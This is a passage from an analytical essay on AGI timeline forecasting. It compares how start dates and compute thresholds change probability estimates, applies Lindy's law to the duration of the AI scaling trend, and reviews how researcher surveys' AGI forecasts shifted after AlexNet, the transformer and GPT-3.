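But the record has not kept rising at the general rate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If Grok 4 still holds the record, the largest run has grown by less than a tenth in almost two years. Companies rarely disclose these figures, so someone may have trained a larger model without announcing it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, guessed that a run Anthropic had postponed to January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

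Meanwhile, capable models have come from smaller runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This may be partly because companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, makes this point and adds that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

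This is a problem for the choice of trial, because on Davidson's definition 2026 may have contained no trials. A year without AGI would be no evidence about AGI if nobody broke the record that year. The total compute used in research would be a better unit now, as he thought it was in principle, but nobody has data on it going back to 2012. Developers have also started to publish pretraining loss. OpenAI released its figures first, and Kaplan (2026) then released Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But loss is unsuitable for defining a trial because it measures the result of training, not what researchers put in.

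### The chance by 2030 from each start

The time-invariant rule, t/(T + t), works with orders of magnitude as well as with years. The table takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations as the record at the end of 2026. Four more years of fivefold annual growth would add 2.8 orders of magnitude. The slower case adds 1.6. It uses 2.5-fold annual growth, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips is rising, according to Epoch AI. The last column instead uses the evolutionary anchor's assumption of even odds of AGI 20 orders of magnitude after the start.

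| Start | Compute at the start | Orders of magnitude since | AGI by 2030, fivefold growth | AGI by 2030, 2.5-fold growth | Even odds after 20 orders, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, $1 of computing | 6.5 × 10⁵ | 20.9 | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 8.9 | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| 2017, the transformer's own run | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.3 | 28% | 18% | 9% |
| 2017, AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10²³ | 3.4 | 45% | 32% | 11% |
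| 2020, GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 3.2 | 46% | 33% | 11% |

The result for a 2017 start depends on which training run is used. Counting from the original transformer's run gives 28%, which is 18 points below the figure for GPT-3, while counting from AlphaGo Zero gives 45%, about one point below it. The three years before GPT-3 contain more than half of the orders of magnitude of compute growth since the transformer, but only about a twentieth of those since AlphaGo Zero.

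Davidson's definition takes the largest training run of any AI system, on the hypothesis that scale drives progress, so AlphaGo Zero is the consistent choice. However, AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, and training it was hardly an attempt at general intelligence. Someone who chooses 2017 because of the transformer might reasonably count only language models, but that restriction assumes a view about which kind of AI leads to AGI and makes the forecast depend on the size of one translation experiment.

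The estimate for AlphaGo Zero is rough, but it has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts two models from 2017 above 10²³ operations and notes that the first models of that size played games. A commenter on Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) calculated about 2 × 10²³ operations for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, and said this was about the same as AlphaGo Zero. Even if the true figure for AlphaGo Zero were a third of the estimate, the chance by 2030 would fall only from 45% to 42%.

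Much of the difference between the percentages in the fourth column and the calendar-year results comes from a forecast of faster growth. If compute rose by the same factor every year, orders of magnitude would be proportional to years, and the time-invariant rule would give the same answer with either. The calendar version gave 22%, 31% and 40% for starts in 2012, 2017 and 2020. Since GPT-3, the known compute record has risen by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Projecting that rate forward gives 38% for a 2020 start, close to the calendar figure. The 46% in the table assumes that growth accelerates to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

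That acceleration may not happen. Epoch AI finds that training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Extending fivefold growth to 2040 would be even harder to defend, because the cost of the largest run, growing 3.5-fold a year, would be about forty million times higher by then.

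In the last column, which places even odds 20 orders of magnitude after the start, the recent dates give between 9% and 11%, and the two readings of 2017 differ by less than two percentage points. As in the calendar-year results, the initial assumption about how hard AGI is matters more than the start date.

### A threshold instead of a famous paper

A compute threshold has an advantage over AlexNet, the transformer or GPT-3 as a starting point. Like the 2000 start date, it gives a reason to ignore earlier failures and doesn't depend on later success. On the debugging hypothesis, AlexNet was over a thousand times too small to be AGI, and the original transformer about forty times. Sevilla and colleagues start their large-scale trend at 4 × 10²¹ operations in late 2015, so the largest runs had passed 10²¹ by then. A 2012 start is therefore too early, while 2017 and 2020 leave out failures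 that should count. With a start at 10²¹ operations and fivefold growth, the time-invariant rule gives a 33% chance of AGI by 2030.

This reason depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power, though, and Davidson was not confident in the exact numbers and did not literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. He also drew two different dates from the same 10¹⁵ operations a second. A machine that powerful became affordable around 2000, but developers did not use two weeks' worth of its output, about 10²¹ operations, on one system until about fifteen years later. The two weeks are also a guess, and an AGI might need less computing power than a brain, in which case 10²¹ is not a minimum.

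The threshold estimate could plausibly be a hundred times too high or too low. If the true threshold is 10¹⁹, it falls between AlexNet and AlphaGo, and the chance of AGI by 2030 is 27%. If it is 10²³, the largest runs reached it in 2017, and the chance is 43%. These probabilities span most of the gap between the forecasts that start in 2012 and 2020. A compute threshold is a better basis for a start date than a famous paper, but nobody can yet locate it precisely enough to choose between those two years.

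The location matters much less under a different model. Davidson also tried a log-uniform distribution, which spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between brain debugging compute and evolution compute. He set aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more compute than evolution did, which leaves 4% for each of the twenty orders of magnitude. This gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 with conservative spending and 29% with aggressive spending. Grok 4's compute covers the first 5.7 orders of magnitude, which leaves 77% of the original probability, and the next 2.8 hold about 11%. The chance of AGI by 2030 is therefore 11/77, or about 14%.

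Moving the threshold down to 10¹⁹ or up to 10²³ changes this by less than half a point. Under a log-uniform distribution, failure at one scale raises the chance of success at the next, because it rules out part of the range. A later start leaves fewer failures to count, which lowers the estimate, but it also spreads the same probability over a shorter range, which raises it. The two effects nearly cancel. However, the model works only for someone who is fairly sure that 10⁴¹ operations, the upper end of the scale, would be enough.

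## Using the same dates to predict how long the current trend will last

The forecasts so far count the years without AGI from a start date. A forecaster can also count the years of fast progress from that date and use the same arithmetic to estimate how long the progress will last. A more recent start date then makes the trend look less likely to continue, because six years of fast progress since 2020 are weaker evidence than fourteen years since 2012.

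### Lindy's law

Under Lindy's law, a forecaster expects something to last about as long again as it already has. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long show business careers last. Cook (2012), in *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé*, applies the law to music. People have listened to Beethoven for two centuries and to Beyoncé for about a decade, so Beethoven might last another two centuries and Beyoncé another decade. Cook warns that such estimates are crude because they use only survival time.

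Under the time-invariant version of the Lindy effect, something that has lasted T years ends within the next t years with probability t/(T + t). This probability is one half when t equals T, so the median remaining life equals the age. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) distinguishes this version from one in which the mean remaining life equals the age. The two are incompatible, because the chance of lasting t more years is T/(T + t) in the median version and the square of that in the mean version.

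Ord also shows that the law can hold for things that don't get sturdier with age. A radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying, but an observer who doesn't know its isotope should expect it to last longer the longer it has already survived, because survival is evidence of slow decay. Similarly, years of AI progress may be evidence that such trends rarely break, without making the next year of progress easier.

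### Two forecasts by Scott Alexander

The blogger Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in two posts in May 2026. The first, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, responds to people who dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that every exponential curve eventually flattens into a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Alexander agrees that the curve must flatten. He thinks the best way to predict when is to understand what drives the trend, and that anyone who can't do this should fall back on Lindy's law.

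He explains the law with two geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is likely. The time-invariant rule gives a chance of about 1 in 900 million for the first geyser and 60/70, or 86%, for the second.

For AI, Alexander counts from 2019, the date that most people "sort of arbitrarily" give for the start of the scaling era. (He also mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, though it appeared in 2018.) Seven years had passed, so he expects the trend to last about seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, the figure he gives. Counting from 2010, the start of the deep learning era, would halve that to 2/(16 + 2), or 11%.

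The 22% also assumes the median version of the law. The mean version gives 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and cuts the median remaining life from seven years to about three. Alexander writes that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has, which could describe either version, but his geyser argument supports the median. He admits he doesn't know what the underlying distribution would mean for AI.

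His other post on Astral Codex Ten, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, addresses people who think that AGI is far away because it needs a breakthrough beyond language models. Here he estimates the wait for the next advance of equal size. The transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen, so the median waits are nine and sixteen years. The chance reaches 25% when t/(T + t) = 1/4, or t = T/3, which is three years for an advance as big as the transformer and a little over five for one as big as deep learning.

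A new advance might still need years of work before it produced AGI. Alexander points out that ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computing power. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted this, arguing that much of the research consisted of experiments that had to be done in sequence and would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's computers.

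### The trend through 2030 and 2040

This table applies the time-invariant rule to both events, as of the end of 2026.

| Start date | Years so far | Trend lasts through 2030 | Trend lasts through 2040 | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 78% | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| 2017 | 9 | 69% | 39% | 31% | 61% |
| 2020 | 6 | 60% | 30% | 40% | 70% |

For each year, the two chances add up to 100% because the rule treats AGI and the end of the trend the same way. Moving the start from 2012 to 2020 raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 50% to 70% and lowers the chance that the trend lasts that long from 50% to 30%.

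Alexander applies the law to the time until a trend "changes shape", which can mean speeding up as well as slowing down. In a separate discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who is apparently Alexander gives equal chances to progress slower than the trend, roughly on it and faster than it. He concludes that AGI has about a 66% chance of arriving within five to ten years, since either of the last two would be enough. Lindy's law with his 2019 start gives a similar figure. Under the law, the trend has a 7/17, or 41%, chance of continuing unchanged for ten years. If half of all breaks are accelerations, progress has about a 71% chance of matching or beating the trend over that period. This is the chance of reaching AGI only if we also assume that the trend leads to AGI within ten years.

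### When AGI depends on the trend

A later start date makes both AGI and the end of the current trend look closer. These predictions are compatible if AGI requires a new kind of system, as LeCun and Marcus believe, because the end of the trend may then bring AGI about. They conflict if AGI can arrive only while the trend lasts, and the forecaster then needs to estimate the chance that AGI comes before the trend ends.

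With a 2020 start, the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2040 is 30%, and so is the chance that the current trend has not ended. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither has happened is 9%. In the other 91% of cases, each is equally likely to have happened first, because the rule applies to both in the same way. If any break in the trend is a slowdown, the chance of AGI by 2040 is therefore half of 91%, or 45.5%, well below the 70% in the table.

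With a first-trial probability for AGI, the arrival of AGI and the end of the trend are no longer equally likely. The calculation multiplies the chance that AGI arrives at each moment by the chance that the trend has lasted until then, and adds up the results. In each cell below, the left number is the chance of AGI by 2040 whether or not the trend continues, and the right number is the chance if AGI can arrive only while the trend lasts.

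| Start date | Time-invariant rule | First-trial probability 1/20 | First-trial probability 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 50% / 37.5% | 29.8% / 21.5% | 11.0% / 7.7% |
| 2017 | 61% / 42.3% | 33.3% / 21.4% | 11.5% / 7.1% |
| 2020 | 70% / 45.5% | 35.9% / 20.2% | 11.8% / 6.2% |

Under the time-invariant rule, a later start still raises the chance of AGI, though by 8 points instead of 20. At 1/20 the date makes almost no difference. Moving the start from 2012 to 2020 lowers the chance from 12.9% to 10.9% at 1/50, and from 7.7% to 6.2% at 1/100. This is because a forecaster who expects a long wait for AGI raises their estimate only slightly when they drop eight years of failure, while losing eight years of progress makes the trend look much less likely to last.

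So dating the era from GPT-3 is a mildly pessimistic choice for someone who uses a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50 and thinks AGI depends on the current trend. This holds only if Lindy's law is a reasonable guide to how long the trend will last, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

### Forecasts that change with the date

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the prediction "fluctuates crazily depending on your start time". In 2018, one year after the transformer, the law would have predicted the next such advance in one more year. Another reader pointed out that the predicted wait was forty years in 2007 but only one year in 2011.

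Alexander's list of landmarks puts the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, but his forecast ignores this 43-year interval. If 43 years is typical for an advance of that size, a median wait of sixteen more years is optimistic. Someone who appears to be Alexander replied that he is trying to estimate the average time between breakthroughs, and would give recent ones more weight because "the regime might have changed".

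That may well be right, but it is the same claim a forecaster makes by choosing a new start date, and it needs the same kind of evidence. A forecaster who uses Lindy's law still has to decide when the current regime began.

Alexander also considers whether the next advance will take longer because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He replies on Astral Codex Ten that growing fields add researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He adds that AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate and that AI systems will increasingly do research themselves. He therefore treats the wait under Lindy's law as an upper bound. These points are reasonable, but a forecaster who uses facts about the field to shorten the wait also has to consider facts that would lengthen it.

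### Noticing a trend late

The geyser argument depends on the walker arriving at a random moment. But people began to ask how long AI progress would last because it was already impressive, so they could hardly have asked in the trend's first months.

Gott's tests of his version of the rule did not have this problem. Ord reports that Gott took all 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared, and all 313 world leaders then in power, regardless of how long each had lasted. By 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within the ranges Gott had given a 95% chance. About 94% of the leaders also fell within their ranges. Nobody chose the AI trend from a complete list of trends in this way.

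If a trend attracts attention only after three years, the random-moment argument applies only to the time since then. A trend that began in 2020 would count as three years old instead of six, and its chance of lasting through 2030 would fall from 60% to 3/7, or 43%. The effect is smaller for earlier start dates, and for 2012 the chance would fall only from 78% to 73%.

Laplace's derivation starts from a prior over the yearly risk that the trend ends and updates on each year the trend survives, so it doesn't assume that we are observing the trend at a random moment. But the forecaster still has to decide whether that prior describes all trends or only those that lasted long enough to be noticed. In the second case, the first three years again provide no evidence.

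Ord partly defends the method. If someone estimates, in every year of every person's life, that the person will live as long again as they already have, half the estimates will be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of lifespans. But the errors are often enormous, because the method gives a newborn almost no time and a ninety-year-old another ninety years. Estimates that balance out across many cases are also little help to someone forecasting a single trend.

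### Limits that people already know about

Lindy's law assumes that a forecaster knows almost nothing about the thing being forecast, and Ord notes that the argument generally fails once the forecaster learns anything more. For example, someone who has waited seventeen minutes for a bus that comes every twenty minutes should expect it soon, whereas Lindy's law would predict another seventeen minutes.

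Caves turned this objection into a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and chose the six that were over ten years old. Gott's formula gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it would die before then, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog drawn at random from the list. All six dogs had died by mid-2008, and none had reached twice its age.

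Forecasters can't predict precisely how long the AI trend will last, but it uses money, chips and electricity, and they know something about the supply of each. They also have Epoch AI's estimate that training runs will reach their longest sensible length around 2027.

Limits of this kind make the risk of a break rise over time. Ord finds that if the yearly risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, and the forecaster doesn't know how high it is, long-lived trends follow the squared formula of the mean version. The chance of lasting through 2030 is then 60% for a 2012 start and 36% for a 2020 start, and the chances for 2040 are 25% and 9%. If the risk rises exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears, which is probably why human lifespans don't show it. The cost of the largest training runs has been growing exponentially, and if the risk that developers run out of money grows at a similar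 rate, Lindy's law isn't suitable for a forecast to 2040.

Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that people who rely on limits should say what their model is, and whether they have worked out obvious things such as the growth of data centres. He writes that forecasters who have tried to model AI progress in detail expect scaling to continue at the current rate for another few years. That is a good answer to anyone who predicts an imminent end on general principles, but it offers little evidence about 2040, which is much more than a few years after 2026.

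Alexander also lists people who predicted too early that a trend would level off. United Nations projections kept showing falling birth rates about to stabilise, and energy forecasters kept expecting growth in solar power to level off. Early in 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to a measure of AI capabilities and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released did not fit that prediction. These cases show that the end of a trend is hard to predict, but Alexander chose them because the forecasters were wrong. His example of a trend that did end is the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engine, but has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the last one and nobody would pay for another.

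The airspeed record also shows why the start date is hard to choose. Each generation of engine had its own start and its own limit, while the record kept rising for much longer. AI may have gone through a similar change. According to a reply on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Alexander, scaling seemed to stall in about 2024 and then recovered. If a forecaster treats that as a change in the trend's shape, the current trend is two years old and has a 33% chance of lasting through 2030. A forecaster who sees reasoning models as the next stage of a longer trend can count from 2012, which raises the chance to 78%.

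## What forecasters said before and after each date

If a new era began in 2012, 2017 or 2020, people who built AI or forecast its progress may have noticed at the time. Researchers answered surveys before and after each date, and several individuals published forecasts or first reactions.

### AlexNet

One of the best-known early forecasts predates AlexNet. At the end of 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, as a skewed distribution with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. Legg didn't need any of the three breakthroughs to expect AGI in the 2020s. His forecast shouldn't be given too much weight, though, since people quote it now because it looks plausible now. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018,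 and with that many, some will look good later by luck.

Groups surveyed before AlexNet were mostly less optimistic than Legg. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects several of these polls. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. At a 2011 conference, the median date that 35 people gave for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

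Müller and Bostrom sent out a questionnaire between November 2012 and May 2013, starting about a month after AlexNet won its contest. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and the median answer was 2040. That figure largely reflects the 72 replies from people at two conferences on AGI, whose median was also 2040. The median was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the 29 respondents from a list of the field's 100 most-cited authors.

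The most-cited authors gave the same year as participants at the 2011 conference. These samples are too small and too different to rule out a change of opinion, but the forecasts contain no sign that AlexNet caused one.

Müller and Bostrom also asked in their survey which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large data sets 35.5%, while 32.5% chose methods not yet known. Logic-based systems, the old core of the field, got only 21.3%. Neural networks were therefore a respectable choice within months of AlexNet, but not the obvious one. Respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they predicted, so people who favoured neural networks did not expect success noticeably sooner.

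The press and the industry reacted faster. In November 2012 John Markoff reported in The New York Times on deep learning's successes in speech, vision and drug discovery, and noted that researchers were wary of the excessive optimism that had hurt the field before. Google bought the start-up founded by AlexNet's three creators in March 2013. At the end of 2012, someone could have said that a new period had begun in machine perception, but calling it a new start for AGI would have gone beyond what most of the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed believed.

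### The transformer

The transformer's inventors did not present it as a step towards AGI. Their 2017 paper ended with plans to apply the design to images, audio and video, and to make it produce output less sequentially. OpenAI saw more in it, and in June 2018, a year after the paper appeared, released GPT-1, a transformer trained first to predict text and then adapted to various language tasks.

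Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI hardly changed. In a 2016 survey, 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran later rounds of the survey, report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061.

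Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in late 2019, with a few corrected questionnaires in March 2020, two months before GPT-3. They contacted 2,652 people and used forecasts of human-level AI from 289 of them. This time, human-level AI meant machines that could perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast was 2060, two years later than the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues got when they reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method. The original analysis of those answers had given 2061.

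Forty-nine people who had answered in 2016 also gave later forecasts that could be matched to their earlier ones. This group saw the 2016 wording both times, and its date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant in such a small sample, but the date would have been expected to move earlier if the transformer had visibly brought AGI closer.

In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, but in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect advances in language processing based on the transformer. If so, researchers recognised within about two years that the transformer had changed the outlook for language, but did not extend that conclusion to AGI.

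### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

Some people drew conclusions about AGI soon after GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI had drawn them beforehand. In February, three months before the release, Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI leaned almost entirely towards the view that scaling up and combining existing techniques would be enough for AGI. Within weeks of the release, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that GPT-3 supported this view. In July, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 showed hints of general intelligence.

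Others were unimpressed by GPT-3. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of its failures at everyday reasoning and argued that it did not really understand what it wrote. Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, called the hype "way too much". But even the critics were arguing about whether scaling would lead to general intelligence, which hardly anyone had asked about AlexNet or the first transformer in their first months.

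In the summer and autumn of 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on how much compute it might take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because scaling had continued to produce progress and partly because she had lowered her bar for what counted as transformative. In 2023 she gave a median of about 2036 for a different target, AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Her largest documented revision therefore came two years after GPT-3.

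Crowd forecasts also moved mostly after 2020. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, opened its main question about AGI in August 2020, so that question has no forecast from before GPT-3. The median for a weaker form of AGI dropped by more than a decade in the spring of 2022, after a run of new models and some months before ChatGPT. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that Metaculus forecasts have gone from about fifty years away to about five. (Language models drafted most of that report under human direction.)

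Machine learning researchers changed their forecasts even later. Grace and colleagues surveyed 738 of them in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3, and got a forecast of 2060, one year earlier than in 2016, before the transformer was published. They surveyed 2,778 in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and got a forecast of 2047, a shift of thirteen years in fifteen months.

### Surveys since 2023

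AI Impacts, the research project behind the Grace surveys, has since reported a 2024 round. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey of a different panel. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047 instead of 2050. Multiplying the experts' conditional forecasts by the 80% chance gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A late start date with a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50 gives 11% to 20% by 2040, so the experts' 20% is at the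 top of that range.

The table gives the year by which each survey put the chance at 50%, and how far away that year was.

| Survey | Respondents | What the machines must do | 50% by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 survey | 352 machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
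| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 machine learning researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 | 41 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical job, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

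The dates in the column come from different groups answering different questions, so the later dates are weak evidence that researchers became more pessimistic after AlexNet or more cautious in recent years. Müller and Bostrom, whose survey gave 2040, set a lower bar than the 2016 survey that gave 2061, and many of their respondents had come to conferences on AGI. The 2047 and 2050 forecasts at the bottom also differ in both panel and question.

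### Wording and respondents

Small changes in a question's wording can shift AGI forecasts more than years of progress do. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents when the probability of AGI would reach a given level, and the other half how probable AGI would be by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first question put a 50% chance of AGI 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away.

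Grace and colleagues also asked some people when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The answers should be similar, since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, but the 2023 forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. They don't know why. The combined forecast for occupations was 2136 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. A forecaster who wanted to show that the transformer and GPT-3 had made researchers more pessimistic could cite the 28-year move from 2136 to 2164.

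Forecasts also depend on who is asked. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* cites a study in which AI experts gave a median of 2061 and readers of a news article about AI gave 2039. In GovAI's own survey, the American public put an even chance at 2026. People who choose to enter AI forecasting contests are far more expert than the public, but they also give early dates. Participants in a 2025 exercise had a median of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

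The choice of analysis method can move a forecast date by a few years. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) gave the 2022 result as 2059, and the later paper gave 2060. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that researchers have to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves. The two-year slip between 2016 and 2019 is therefore too small to be meaningful.

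The 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 is much harder to attribute to the survey's methods. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the questions as almost entirely identical from round to round. The 2023 round invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the new groups held similar opinions to the old ones. Even the form of the question that drew later forecasts produced an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, so the sample may differ from the field, but that bias would have had to change sharply in one year to produce the shift.

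### What an unchanged date means

A forecast that stays near 2060 for six years does not necessarily mean that researchers learned nothing from the transformer or GPT-3. In the formula m/(N − 1 + n + m), the chance of AGI reaches one half when m equals N − 1 + n. Each year without AGI adds a year to that median wait, and the wait also starts a year later, so the predicted date moves two years later. Someone who gave 2061 in 2016 and then learned only that AGI had not arrived would have given 2073 by 2022. The researchers gave 2060, and the 13-year difference reflects what they learned from progress in the field, or a fixed schedule they already had in mind.

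The researchers' forecasts were never close to those implied by counting failures from 1956. By the end of 2016 there had been 60 failures, so with one virtual success the median wait is at least 60 years, whatever the first-trial probability. The researchers' wait was 45 years. A count from 2012 would give the same wait with a first-trial probability of 1/42. To match the 24 years of the 2023 survey, a count from 2012 would need a first-trial probability of 1/14, and a count from 2020 would need 1/22. Researchers don't make forecasts this way, but the conversion gives an idea of how optimistic the first-trial probability must be for a late start date to match their forecasts.

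Habit may explain some of these numbers. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when the question is asked. Their own survey gave 27 years, and the 2023 and 2026 surveys gave 24. The surveys from 2016 to 2022 don't fit this pattern, so habit can't explain the whole history.

### Slow forecasters or a date constructed later

Forecasts changed long after the events. Forecasters may have been slow to recognise that a new regime had begun, or people may have chosen its start date only later, once they knew which of many promising results had led to further progress.

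Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected too little, AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon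 as 2027.

That record makes slowness a believable explanation for earlier years too, but it can't show that a regime began in any particular year. Grace and colleagues provide some evidence on the starting date. They asked researchers whether their own area had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time in it, and 67% chose the second half in 2016, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The share was highest four years after AlexNet, which fits a speed-up in the early 2010s. If visibly faster progress across AI had begun in 2017 or 2020, the share should probably have risen after 2016. The comparison is rough because each respondent's career covers different years, and someone who started in 2013 could not compare the deep learning period with the one before it.

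Forecasts for individual tasks are also evidence against 2017 and 2020. For 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in the later rounds predicted a later year than researchers had in 2016. These answers are noisy, since Zhang and colleagues had found several milestones moving earlier by 2019. Still, it would be odd for forecasts to move later if researchers had seen a new era begin between the surveys.

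Forecasters' slowness to react explains much of why they didn't treat 2012 as a turning point at the time. The results in vision and speech were public, investors acted on them within months, and by 2016 most researchers reported that their field had sped up. A well-informed person in 2013 could have dated a new period in AI to the early 2010s, though the choice of AlexNet as its start, over the earlier speech and traffic-sign results, seems to have been made in hindsight.

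The 2017 date was assigned almost entirely in hindsight. The transformer's inventors announced it as a translation system, and two years later researchers had adjusted their expectations for AI writing novels but not for human-level AI. GPT-1's developers understood part of the transformer's value early, which shows good judgement about language models but not that anyone in 2017 could have announced a new era in the pursuit of AGI.

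Of the three dates, 2020 is the only one that people at the time named as the start of a new era, and they gave the same reason people give today. The forecasters who took two or three more years to agree look slow. This evidence calls for some caution, because somebody hails nearly every landmark as the start of a new era, as Herbert Simon did with Logic Theorist, and people now remember the enthusiasts of 2020 because scaling kept working. If the era began when researchers as a group changed their forecasts, it began between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, after all three candidate dates.

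## Whether a date chosen afterwards builds hindsight into the prior

Almost nobody in 2017 described the transformer as the start of a new era, and AlexNet owes part of its fame to what came after it. A critic can turn this into a charge against any forecast that counts from a recent breakthrough:

1. A prior should not depend on evidence that the forecaster will later use to update it.
2. 2012, 2017 and 2020 stand out only because of the progress that followed.
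3. A prior that starts at one of these dates therefore already contains that progress.
4. A forecaster who then raises the estimate because AI has progressed counts the same progress twice.

### The cost of counting progress twice

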